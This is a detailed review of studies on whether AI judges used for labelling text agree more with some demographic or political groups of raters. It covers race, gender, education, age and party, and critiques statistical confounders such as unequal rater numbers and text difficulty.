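Brown and colleagues added two collections of comments labelled toxic or not, one from Wikipedia and one from a 2023 project called NLPositionality. Three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash) labelled each text using three differently worded prompts. For every human label, the team recorded whether the model's label matched it exactly. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of agreement changed with the rater's gender (man or not), race (white or not) and education (college-educated or not), the prompt, and how much the raters disagreed about the text.

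| Dataset | Race matched more often | Gender matched more often | Education matched more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | White | Not men (GPT-4o mini only) | No college degree |
| POPQUORN, politeness | White | Not men | College degree |
| NLPositionality, toxicity | Non-white | Not men | No college degree |
| Wikipedia, toxicity | (not recorded) | Men | No clear difference |

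(Some of the politeness results were not statistically significant.)

Within each dataset, the three models mostly favoured the same group, but that group changed from one dataset to the next. The leanings were also small. Brown and colleagues report probabilities of agreeing with a group that range from 0.46 to 0.55. These appear to be regression coefficients converted to probabilities, with 0.5 meaning no leaning, rather than raw agreement rates. If so, a judge that agreed with one group's labels 60% of the time would agree with the other group's 56% to 65% of the time.

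Occhipinti and colleagues used 43,402 judgments by 971 people from DEMO, a collection assembled by Orlikowski and colleagues. Of these judgments, 84% came from POPQUORN, and the rest are ratings of how intimate tweets are. The 23 judges were open models from five families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and included 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions. The prompt did not mention any demographic group. The team used the similarity score s to compare each judge with each group's label distribution.

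A judge's default profile is the group it matches best under these conditions. Some group has to rank first even if the judge ignores the text, so a default profile is informative only if the same group ranks first across models, tasks and methods.

The average gap in s between white and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 means that about a fifth of the judge's probability would have to move one point further to match Black raters than to match white raters. Averaged over the three tasks, every model was closest to college-educated raters. The gap between men and women was below 0.01.

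Results differed between tasks in ways the averages don't show. All 12 instruction-tuned judges were closest to college-educated raters on politeness, but 9 of them were closest to raters with a high school education or less on offensiveness. Brown and colleagues found the same reversal. Both studies also found that judges tended to be closer to white raters on both POPQUORN tasks. They disagree mainly about whether this holds for other data and whether the difference is large enough to matter.

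### Race, and the number of raters

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and a Claude model label texts from POPQUORN. They sampled three raters per text and measured the distance in scale points between each rater's label and the judge's. Both judges were further from Black raters than from white raters, by 0.19 to 0.22 points on offensiveness and 0.14 to 0.15 points on politeness. But raters' characteristics explained little of the variation in distance, and Schäfer and colleagues did not think either judge had one clear default profile.

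Alipour and colleagues made the widest comparison in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*. They combined 219,359 labels from five datasets of offensive or hateful text. For each text, they averaged the labels within each racial group, then correlated these averages with the labels from two judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, with a dash where a dataset had too few raters from a group.

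| Dataset | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes (Sap and colleagues) | – | 0.72 | – | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The gap between Black and white raters was the only one that appeared in all five datasets with both judges. The evidence for it was weaker when the team used each group's majority label instead of its average, and for Gemini two of the five gaps could then have been zero.

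White raters outnumber Black raters in all five datasets, though, and as in DICES, that alone tends to make a judge appear to match white raters better. Each POPQUORN comment has about eight raters, roughly six of them white and one Black. Suppose that two raters' labels correlate at 0.3, slightly more than in DICES, and that a judge would correlate at 0.79 with the average label of a very large pool from either group. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the judge would then correlate at 0.67 with the average of six white raters and at 0.43 with one Black rater. These are almost exactly the figures in the table, so the difference in the number of raters could account for the whole POPQUORN gap.

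Other evidence suggests that small group size doesn't explain the lean towards white raters. POPQUORN has even fewer Asian raters than Black raters, yet GPT-4o mini matched the Asian raters better. Brown et al. and Schäfer et al. also compared their judges with individual raters instead of group averages. With this method, having few raters makes a group's results less certain but doesn't lower them, and both teams still found a lean towards white raters.

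The score s has a related problem. Suppose that half of white people and half of Black people would rate a comment 2, and the rest of each group would rate it 4. The dataset contains four white raters, who split evenly, and one Black rater, who gives either a 2 or a 4.

| Judge's prediction | s with the four white raters | Average s with the one Black rater |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on each of the five points | 0.85 | 0.65 |
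| 100% on a rating of 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The judge that spreads its probability across answers appears to favour white raters by 0.20, although the groups do not differ. The judge that puts all its probability on one answer shows no gap. The problem therefore mostly affects base models, whose predictions are usually more spread out.

To test whether the number of raters from each group affected the gaps, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rater per group for each text and recalculated the gaps, averaging over 20 draws. The base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps also shrank but still favoured white raters in every model. The team therefore still defends the order of the groups for instruction-tuned judges but does not interpret the size of the gaps. The 0.089 figure for base models mostly results from how many people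 in each group rated each text.

Running Omar and colleagues' replacement test within each group would allow a fair comparison between groups, because the test uses the same number of human labels for every text. But it requires at least three raters from the group for each text, and POPQUORN averages only about one Black rater per comment.

### Gender, education and age

Race shows a more consistent pattern than any other characteristic. On gender, Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges matched women's labels better than men's on POPQUORN, but Schäfer and colleagues found no effect on the same data with newer models. Alipour and colleagues found that judges matched women slightly better in the Measuring Hate Speech data and men slightly better in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, with no reliable difference in the other three datasets.

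Schäfer and colleagues found that, on politeness, the judges were 0.34 to 0.57 points closer to every other education group than to people who had not finished high school. But those people supplied only 76 of the 11,151 politeness labels. Raters with a high school diploma, a college degree or a graduate degree differed from one another by only about 0.1 points.

Age may matter more than these studies suggest. According to *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), POPQUORN's ratings of both offensiveness and politeness differed most between age groups. Schäfer and colleagues found that the judges were about 0.01 points further from a rater's offensiveness label for each additional year of the rater's age. A 40-year age difference therefore corresponds to roughly 0.4 points, about twice the gap between Black and white raters. Most of Occhipinti and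 colleagues' instruction-tuned judges were also closest to the youngest raters on average, although the best-matched age group varied by task. Brown and colleagues did not include age in their regressions, so they could not have found an age difference.

### Legal judgments and raters from other regions

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for 25 numbers that a court might have to judge reasonable, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, as the models did, and the rest gave an ideal amount. The researchers compared the sets of 25 answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the numbers in two sets are in the same proportions.

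| Group | Similarity to models | Comparison group | Similarity to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.702 | Non-white | 0.686 |
| Men | 0.702 | Women | 0.695 |
| Aged 45 or older | 0.706 | Aged 18 to 44 | 0.691 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.706 | Less education | 0.687 |

Patel and colleagues overstate the evidence when they report that all four differences are highly significant. They compared the groups by repeatedly drawing answers at random from each group's responses. The published test statistics imply about 10,000 draws per group, but only about 250 people answered the question about reasonable amounts, and about 65 of them were non-white. With enough draws, even a difference that arose by chance from the choice of those 65 people would look significant.

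The human groups differed significantly from each other on only three of the 25 questions, once by education, twice by gender and never by race or age. The models differed much more from people in general, which a developer would miss by checking only which group the models resembled most. For example, the median answer for how long the government can reasonably detain an immigrant before deportation was 10 days among people and 90 days among models.

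Patel and colleagues found the models closer to older people, whereas the AI judges that rated offensiveness tended to be closer to younger people. Both results may be right, since the tasks have little in common, but a default profile measured on one task is evidently a poor guide to the profile on another.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, looked at raters' regions as well as their demographics. They ran four small Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four content-moderation datasets and identified "ghost predictions", model labels that no human rater had chosen for the same text. They summarised each model by how unusual its ghost predictions were, and each rater by how far their labels departed from the model's predictions. By this measure, all four models diverged from raters in Sub-Saharan Africa.

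The method works even if raters labelled different texts. But it summarises each rater with three numbers, the quartiles of these scores, which don't show which texts the rater and the model disagreed on. Ghost predictions also depend on how many people rated a text. In the dataset with 32 raters per text, the raters together used 92% of the available labels on average, so the models could choose few labels that no rater had used. In a dataset with about six raters per text, the raters used only 35%.

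### Exact matches and near misses

Brown and colleagues counted a judge's label as correct only if it matched the rater's exactly, so a rating one point off counted the same as one four points off. Small misses count less than large ones in the score s and in Schäfer and colleagues' distances.

Suppose that a judge is certain a comment deserves a 2 for offensiveness. Half of the white raters agree and the other half choose 3. Half of the Black raters also agree with the judge, but the other half choose 5. (The numbers are invented.)

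| | White raters | Black raters |
|---|---|---|
| Chose 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Chose 3 | 50% | 0 |
| Chose 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Exact matches with the judge | 50% | 50% |
| Average distance from the judge | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Similarity score s | 0.875 | 0.625 |

A regression on exact matches would show that this judge treats the groups equally, while Occhipinti and colleagues' method would show a gap of 0.25, more than five times their average for instruction-tuned models. Both calculations are correct, but if a moderator removes every comment rated 4 or higher, the judge's errors matter much more to the Black raters, half of whom wanted this comment removed.

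This can't explain all of the disagreement between the studies. In Brown and colleagues' study, NLPositionality and the Wikipedia data have only two labels, so near misses are impossible. The racial gaps of Occhipinti and colleagues' instruction-tuned models also mostly grew when the team used a cruder measure that ignores the size of a miss.

### Merging Black and Asian raters

Brown and colleagues combined all raters who were not white into one group to test whether judges favour majorities over minorities. This gave them larger samples, but if a judge matches Asian raters well and Black raters badly, the result for "non-white" raters depends on how many of each the dataset contains.

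Suppose a judge agrees with 60% of white raters' labels, 50% of Black raters' and 65% of Asian raters'. These rates are invented, but the racial shares of raters below are the ones Alipour and colleagues report for two real datasets.

| Dataset | Black raters | Asian raters | Agreement with both combined | Agreement with white raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 13% | 8% | 56% | 60% |
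| NLPositionality | 7% | 21% | 61% | 60% |

The same judge appears to favour white raters in POPQUORN and non-white raters in NLPositionality, even though its agreement with each group did not change. Brown and colleagues found this reversal and took it as a sign that judges have no general racial leaning.

Some evidence suggests that merging contributed to it. In NLPositionality, GPT-4o mini's labels correlated about equally with those of Asian and white raters (0.65 and 0.66) but less with those of Black raters (0.41). Santy and colleagues, who created NLPositionality, had found that GPT-4's hate-speech labels matched those of Asian Americans better than those of white Americans.

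The racial make-up of the NLPositionality raters is also unclear. The project recruited volunteers through Lab in the Wild, a website of online experiments open to anyone. Brown and colleagues count 296 white and 766 non-white raters. Alipour and colleagues kept only 412 raters from the same source, 62% of them white. Many of the people in Brown and colleagues' non-white group may have had no recorded ethnicity, or one that Alipour and colleagues did not use. Neither paper explains the difference, so the reversal depends on the dataset with the least clear racial groups.

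### Difficulty and other confounders

In Brown and colleagues' study, disagreement among raters predicted the judge's agreement much better than gender, race or education did. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p log p / log n

where p is the share of raters who chose each label and n is the number of labels. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when raters split evenly.

Some of this relationship is automatic. If raters of a yes-or-no question split 90 to 10, the entropy H is 0.47 and no judge can agree with more than 90% of them. If they split 50 to 50, H is 1 and every judge agrees with exactly half. Entropy would therefore predict agreement even for a judge that always sided with one group. The fact that it predicts agreement well shows that raters often disagree, but is not evidence that the judge is neutral between them.

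Alipour and colleagues' measure of a text's difficulty is the same entropy on a different scale. In their regression, gender, race and the choice of dataset explained almost none of the variation in exact agreement (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means the model explains nothing). Adding difficulty, the label itself and two characteristics of the raters raised this to 0.213. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in human labels. Demographics accounted for about 8% of the variance in whether people labelled tweets as sexist, and the content of the tweet mattered most.

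Text difficulty can also be a confounder: a factor that differs between groups and affects agreement. It can therefore create or hide a gap. Suppose a judge agrees with raters of every group 80% of the time on easy texts and 50% of the time on hard ones. If half of the texts given to white raters are hard, the judge will agree with them 65% of the time. If 80% of the texts given to Black raters are hard, it will agree with them 56% of the time. The nine-point gap arises only because Black raters received a larger share of hard texts. Controlling for difficulty removes it, as does having everyone rate the same texts.

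In Alipour and colleagues' data, the gap between Black and white raters widened after the controls were added, with the coefficient for Black raters going from −0.071 to −0.118. If a judge agreed with white raters 60% of the time, roughly the average in this data, the second coefficient would mean it agreed with Black raters about 57% of the time. This difference is small and similar in size to those Brown and colleagues found, although the two teams describe their results quite differently. It also mainly reflects two of the five datasets, the Social Bias Inference Corpus and Measuring Hate Speech, which supply 91% of the labels.

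One of the variables that Alipour and colleagues controlled for, a rater's sensitivity, is not a confounder in this sense. Sensitivity is how offensive the rater found a text compared with other people who rated it, and judges agreed more with sensitive raters. If members of one group tend to find comments more offensive, sensitivity is part of what distinguishes the group, and controlling for it would remove some of the difference that a study of bias is meant to measure. A developer who wants to know whether a judge serves Black users as well as white users therefore needs the gap measured without this control, while a researcher trying to explain the gap needs it measured both with and without the control.

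### Which models the studies tested

Brown and colleagues suggest that their results come from the data and the raters, because three models from different companies leaned the same way within each dataset. But the models could also share a bias. Patel and colleagues note that developers may train models on overlapping web text with similar methods, so independently built models can give very similar answers. Agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measurements.

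The results also depend on which models were tested. Brown and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, whereas almost half of Occhipinti and colleagues' judges were base models. The base models had the largest gaps, but those gaps were also the least reliable. Developers rarely use base models as judges, so the results for instruction-tuned models are more relevant. None of these studies tested today's strongest models.

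Even instruction-tuned models do not all favour white raters on every task. On politeness and intimacy, all 12 of Occhipinti and colleagues' instruction-tuned judges matched white raters better than Black raters. On offensiveness, the average gap was only 0.023, and three of the 12 did not match white raters better. A study of offensiveness that tested only those three would have reported no gap or a reversed one.

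## Agreement with liberal and conservative raters

The studies that disagree about whether AI judges agree more with white or college-educated raters did not compare the judges with supporters of different parties. Such comparisons are rare even for political texts, where one might expect party to matter most. The most direct one uses comments on news about LGBTQ+ people.

### Comments on LGBTQ+ news

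Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, collected 3,750 comments from the YouTube channels of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. One Democrat, one Republican and one Independent labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards the LGBTQ+ community, or as irrelevant to it. Agreement between Democrats and Independents had a kappa of 0.477. The kappa was 0.408 between Republicans and Democrats, and 0.396 between Republicans and Independents. By comparison, it was 0.449 between the 98 raters who said they were LGBTQ+ and the other raters.

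Three language models then labelled the same comments without any training on them. The table shows how often each model chose the same label as the rater from each party.

| Model | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 58.6% | 55.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5% | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 50.9% | 48.1% |

All three models agreed least with Republican raters, 3 to 4 points less than with Democrats. Unequal group sizes complicate the racial comparisons, but they can't explain this gap because each party supplied one label per comment. For GPT-4o mini, the gap was about twice as large on positive comments as on negative ones. The model disagreed with Republican raters more about which comments were supportive than about which were hostile.

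Republicans may have understood the comments differently, but the Republicans in this sample may also have been less careful. Careless labels agree less with all other labels, including a model's. If the three groups held the same views and differed only in care, the kappas would imply that two Republicans agree with each other at roughly 0.408 × 0.396 / 0.477 = 0.34, and two Democrats at 0.49. If Republicans had distinct views, they should agree with each other more than they agree with Democrats. Only one Republican rated each comment, so the data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

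Carelessness alone doesn't seem to explain some of the published examples. One comment cheered on a backlash against the brewer Anheuser-Busch, with a pun on "trans" in the company's name. The Republican rater labelled it positive, and the other two labelled it negative. The Republican may have been reporting approval of the comment instead of its attitude to LGBTQ+ people. If so, the rater misread the task in a way that depended on their politics.

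Differences between the labels also carry over to models trained on them. Pofcher and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama 3 on labels from Democrats, Republicans and Independents, then ran all three on 50,000 new comments from each channel. The Democratic and Independent versions agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.670, and the Republican version agreed with each of them at about 0.57.

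An earlier study, *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023), used more raters from each party. At least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents judged whether each of 2,310 comments on political news was offensive. Democrats and Independents again agreed most, with a kappa of 0.43. One careless rater has less effect when each party has several, so this result makes a real difference in views more plausible.

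Any two parties also agreed with each other more than any party agreed with any of nine automatic classifiers. This is weak evidence about current judges, because the classifiers were older and specialised, and the team had deliberately included many comments on which the classifiers disagreed.

Weerasooriya and colleagues balanced the parties because a pilot on Mechanical Turk had attracted 66% Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. A pool like that would hide the gap that Pofcher and colleagues found. GPT-4o mini's agreement would be 58.5% if weighted by those shares, compared with 57.8% if the parties were weighted equally.

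### Hate speech in election posts

Conservatives sometimes apply labels for harmful speech more often than liberals do. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 Mechanical Turk workers labeled 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. Raters further to the right applied the label "hate speech" more often (a correlation of about 0.14) and labeled posts as speculation slightly less often (about −0.07).

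Only six of the 34 raters called themselves conservative or very conservative, and only three were Republicans. The statistical tests treated about 3,000 labels as independent, although each rater supplied roughly 88 of them. One or two unusually strict conservatives could therefore have produced the correlation.

If the pattern is real, the target of the speech probably helps to explain it. The posts in Sap and colleagues' study attacked Black people, and conservatives rated them as less racist than liberals did. The posts in Wang and colleagues' study all contained the words "election" and "2024", and the study's definition of hate speech covered false statements that damage a person's reputation as well as hostility based on identity, so an attack on Donald Trump could qualify. Wang and colleagues don't break the labels down by target, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

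Experiments suggest that people's responses to abusive social media posts depend partly on whom the posts target. *Toxic speech and limited demand for content moderation on social media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) reported two randomised experiments with about 8,900 people. Both the severity of an attack and its target affected whether participants wanted platforms to act. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed invented hateful posts to 2,622 Germans and Americans. The type and severity of the message mattered most, but the researchers also found signs that partisans favoured their own side.

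The mix of posts in a dataset can therefore decide whether liberals or conservatives look stricter. In an invented example, liberals label 80% of attacks on minorities and 30% of attacks on Republican politicians as hateful, while conservatives label 60% and 50%. If 90% of the posts attack minorities and the rest attack Republican politicians, liberals label 75% of all posts as hateful and conservatives label 59%. If only 10% attack minorities, the figures are 35% and 51%. A judge that copied the liberals would look too strict to conservatives in the first dataset and too lenient in the second.

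Wang and colleagues compared six models with the majority vote of three raters per post, but did not report how well the models matched each political group. For hate speech, the models' kappas ranged from 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Kappa averaged 0.32 between pairs of human raters and 0.62 between pairs of models. If raters were assigned to posts at random, at least two of the three would be conservative for only about 7% of posts, so the models' kappas with the majority vote would mostly measure agreement with liberals and centrists.

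### How slanted people find chatbot answers

A much larger study asked members of both parties to judge chatbots' answers to political questions. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of the answers, about 18 per person.

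The participants saw two answers to the same question side by side, without the models' names. Hiding the names keeps people from marking down an answer because they dislike the company. Pairing makes it easier to compare models, because a person who places everything one step too far left shifts both answers equally, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. But pairing can't establish whether an answer is left of centre, because that still depends on where the rater puts the centre.

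Democrats and Republicans often agreed on which way the models' answers leaned. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both groups saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, and saw it in all eight companies' models, while Democrats saw it in seven. Averaged over all raters, the models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. OpenAI's had the strongest perceived slant, about four times Google's.

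A second round covered the major models released by late summer 2025. In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall writes that Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats or Independents did. Democrats saw it in three of the five models shown, though Hall's summary says that even they saw it in almost all of them. All three groups gave higher quality ratings to answers that people rated as unslanted.

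On the death penalty, for example, people saw an Alibaba model's answer as left-leaning. It recommended abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. They saw a Google model's answer as neutral. It gave arguments from both sides and noted that there was no consensus. They saw an Amazon model's answer as fairly right-leaning.

Westwood and colleagues also told the models to be neutral. The answers then used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people found them better and less slanted. According to the Polarization Research Lab, the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

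People may see a correct answer as biased or a factually wrong one as neutral, as Hall tells Harrison. Westwood and colleagues chose mostly questions about values, which facts alone can't resolve, and they don't think people were mistaking plain facts for bias. But they caution that perception is only one way to assess political content.

An AI judge needs separate tests for how it orders the models and where it places neutral. It could rank answers from left to right much as both parties do and still put the centre where only one of them would. Hall reports that models' own grades of political bias often differ from Americans' perceptions, but his article includes no figures on how often they differ or which party's perceptions they match better.

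### AI judges of political slant

Researchers who use AI judges to measure slant often check them against other AI judges. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put chatbots through role-played political dilemmas. They picked three AI judges that had leaned differently in earlier trials (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and had them place the responses on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges agreed at weighted kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

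Khetan and Khetan then tested the judges on three prepared responses:

| Response | Average score |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +50.1 |
| Balanced | +15.5 |
| Right-leaning | −62.3 |

They conclude that the judges strongly penalise right-leaning responses. But the score places a response on a political scale and doesn't rate its quality, so −62.3 means only that the judges considered the response very conservative. The response may have been more extreme than the left-leaning one.

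The balanced response's score is harder to explain. It was left of zero, 78 points from the right-leaning response but only 35 from the left-leaning one. The judges may have a left-leaning idea of balance, or the response may not have been quite balanced. The scale could also be responsible, because judges score five liberal and five conservative traits, and "nuanced pragmatism" appears to be one of the liberal ones. A balanced response would score high on that trait whatever the judge's politics. The test used only one response of each kind and no human raters, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

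Judges can agree closely and still share a lean. If every judge placed every response 15 points further left, they would agree just as well as before. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used judges from China, the EU and the US, which agreed at an alpha of 0.91 on one set of responses and 0.82 on another. They agreed least about the war between Russia and Ukraine. The paper acknowledges that a model's own leanings can't be separated from its labels.

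Judges can also disagree about what counts as taking a side. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judges gave the same label to 93.9% of answers (kappa 0.885), but to only 88.6% of those on climate change, where they often disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus as fact is a political position. This is another form of Hall's problem of facts and neutrality, and liberal and conservative raters might well disagree about it too.

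Other panels of judges agreed much less. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) asked four models to rate encyclopedia articles about 1,394 politicians as neutral or biased for or against their subject. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rated 86.9% neutral. Overall alpha was 0.403, but 88% of the judges' ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale, so they mostly differed in strictness. All four, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, which Grok had written, than in Wikipedia.

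That comparison is more trustworthy than the share of articles that any one judge rates as neutral, because a judge's strictness affects the ratings of both encyclopedias. But it still depends on what the judges count as neutral, and Vlahos and colleagues say that the judges' agreement with human annotators still needs to be verified.

In *Clash of Languages* (2026), one of three candidate judges tended to score refusals in the opposite direction from the other two. Its scores correlated with theirs at −0.35 and −0.49, while theirs correlated with each other at 0.73. Comparing judges can therefore reveal a faulty one, but it can't show which of the others matches people.

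Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found signs of a shared political lean in models that labelled news articles. The models often classified neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A judge that placed every article slightly too far left would make both errors, calling neutral articles left-leaning and far-right articles merely right-leaning.

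Some studies do check their judges against people, but they average the people's labels:

- *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five models with human scores for the partisanship of 250 news segments. The models accounted for 75% to 84% of the variance in the average human score.
- *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had three volunteers from the team's own laboratory place 100 responses on a left–right scale. Their average correlated at 0.626 with the average of three judges.
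- *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) had three people label political documents as left, centre or right. They agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed with them 62.7% of the time.

The television result is the strongest. Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini matched the human scores about equally well, although earlier research had reported different political leanings for them. Averaging the human scores could still hide a difference between parties. If Republicans placed every segment 10 points further left than Democrats did, a judge whose scores followed the average would correlate almost perfectly with both groups, even if its zero point matched only one of them.

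### The effect of party labels

A judge's verdict can also depend on the stated author of a text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated an experiment in which ten people had judged whether 200 statements from Austrian party manifestos were positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Each statement appeared either without a party or with one of four party labels. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy".

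People rated statements more positively when they carried the Greens' label, and more negatively when they carried that of the far-right Freedom Party. The labels of the two centrist parties made no difference. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave every version of every statement to four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta. The models shifted in the same directions, but they also responded to the centrist parties:

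| Label added | Change in share rated positive |
|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points |

The label of the centre-right People's Party made the models more negative, but the effect was small and statistically clear only after adjusting for differences between statements.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party labels influence models more than people. When they applied the original study's analysis to the models' ratings, the Greens' label raised the chance of a positive rating by 45.6 points for models, compared with 22 points for people. The table's smaller figure for the Greens comes from a simpler analysis that doesn't adjust for differences between statements. The models' ratings also varied less at random than people's, which makes an influence look stronger in this kind of regression. The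 finding about the Social Democrats is firmer, since their label had a clear effect on models and an estimated effect of zero on people.

Party labels also changed how closely GPT-4o agreed with the human coders. Alpha was 0.68 for statements labelled as the Social Democrats' and 0.37 for those labelled as the Freedom Party's. A validation study that sampled mostly centre-left statements would therefore make GPT-4o look much better than one that sampled mostly far-right statements.

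Using the party label is sometimes reasonable, because "modern and objective" may mean something different in a Freedom Party manifesto than in a Green one, and a person who knows Austrian politics would take that into account. When the task is to judge the words alone, using the label is a problem. Researchers can then remove party names, or swap them and keep only the verdicts that stay the same, much as Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of answers. Both methods are hard to apply to articles about well-known politicians, such as those that Vlahos and colleagues' judges rated.

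These models are now old, and the experiment covers one issue in one country. It also tested the effect of the party named in the text, not the politics of the rater whose labels a judge should match. Telling a judge to answer as a Democrat or a Republican is a third kind of test.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic checked their graders

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an automated test of political bias in chatbots. Neither company reports comparing its grader with human raters whose politics were known.

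OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers it wrote to illustrate its own standard of objectivity, and it mentions no human raters. Its estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias therefore depends on that standard. The estimate also partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

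Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing sides. A grader reads both responses and decides whether they are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. This is easier than placing a single answer on a left–right scale, because the grader can compare the two answers without deciding where the centre is. But a grader that found conservative arguments less convincing could still misjudge the comparison.

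Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader "instead of human raters". Sonnet 4.5's grades for even-handedness agreed with Claude Opus 4.1's on 94% of a sample and with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92%. Human raters agreed only 85% of the time in a similar evaluation, and Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than human raters. Anthropic doesn't report the raters' party affiliations.

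That 85% could hide a large partisan difference. Suppose half the raters are Democrats and half are Republicans, and two raters from the same party agree 95% of the time, while two from different parties agree 75% of the time. Pairs drawn at random will agree about 85% of the time, which could also happen if party made no difference. When party does matter, a very consistent grader could be matching one party and not the other.

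Claude and GPT-5 sometimes applied different standards of even-handedness when grading pairs of responses. In the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response stayed neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, or in which one side received a clearly more persuasive answer. Claude marked both kinds of pair as uneven. The grades differed most for Meta's Llama 4, which scored 66% in the main test, while the other five models scored between 89% and 97%. Claude's standard seems closer to what Anthropic set out to measure, but the comparison can't show which standard Democrats or Republicans would share.

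Hall objects to companies grading themselves on political bias, partly because the public is unlikely to trust the results. (He is a paid adviser to Meta on other matters.) He would instead ask a representative sample of Americans, though doing this regularly is expensive. He suggests training AI judges on periodic surveys of users, but he told Harrison in May 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately.

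Among these studies of language models on political material, only Pofcher and colleagues report agreement scores for current-style judges separately by party, and their models were small or are now dated. A similar check on a neutrality grader would need Democrats, Republicans and Independents to grade the same pairs of answers, with at least two raters from each party per pair. Researchers could then compare how closely the grader agrees with each party's raters to how closely those raters agree with each other. Pofcher and colleagues could not make this comparison for every party because they had only one Republican rater per comment.

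## AI judges tested against separate cultural groups of raters

Few studies have several people from each group rate the same material. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this with American and Chinese raters, and had six AI judges that can interpret images rate the same material. Their benchmark is called VOIR DIRE.

### Two pools, one set of images

VOIR DIRE has 626 images in 313 pairs. Each pair shows an American and a mainland Chinese version of the same thing, such as a celebratory meal, and has one question to answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Food and drink account for 147 pairs, architecture and symbols for 102, and fashion and people for 64. An image generator made all the pictures with matched settings so that differences in image quality would not favour one country.

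The team wanted topics on which Americans and people in mainland China disagree, and convenience-store food is a typical example. Americans tend to associate it with low quality, while convenience stores in mainland China are a common source of fresh, reliable meals. The team dropped material on which people from both countries were bound to agree, such as whether a dark suit is appropriate for a law firm.

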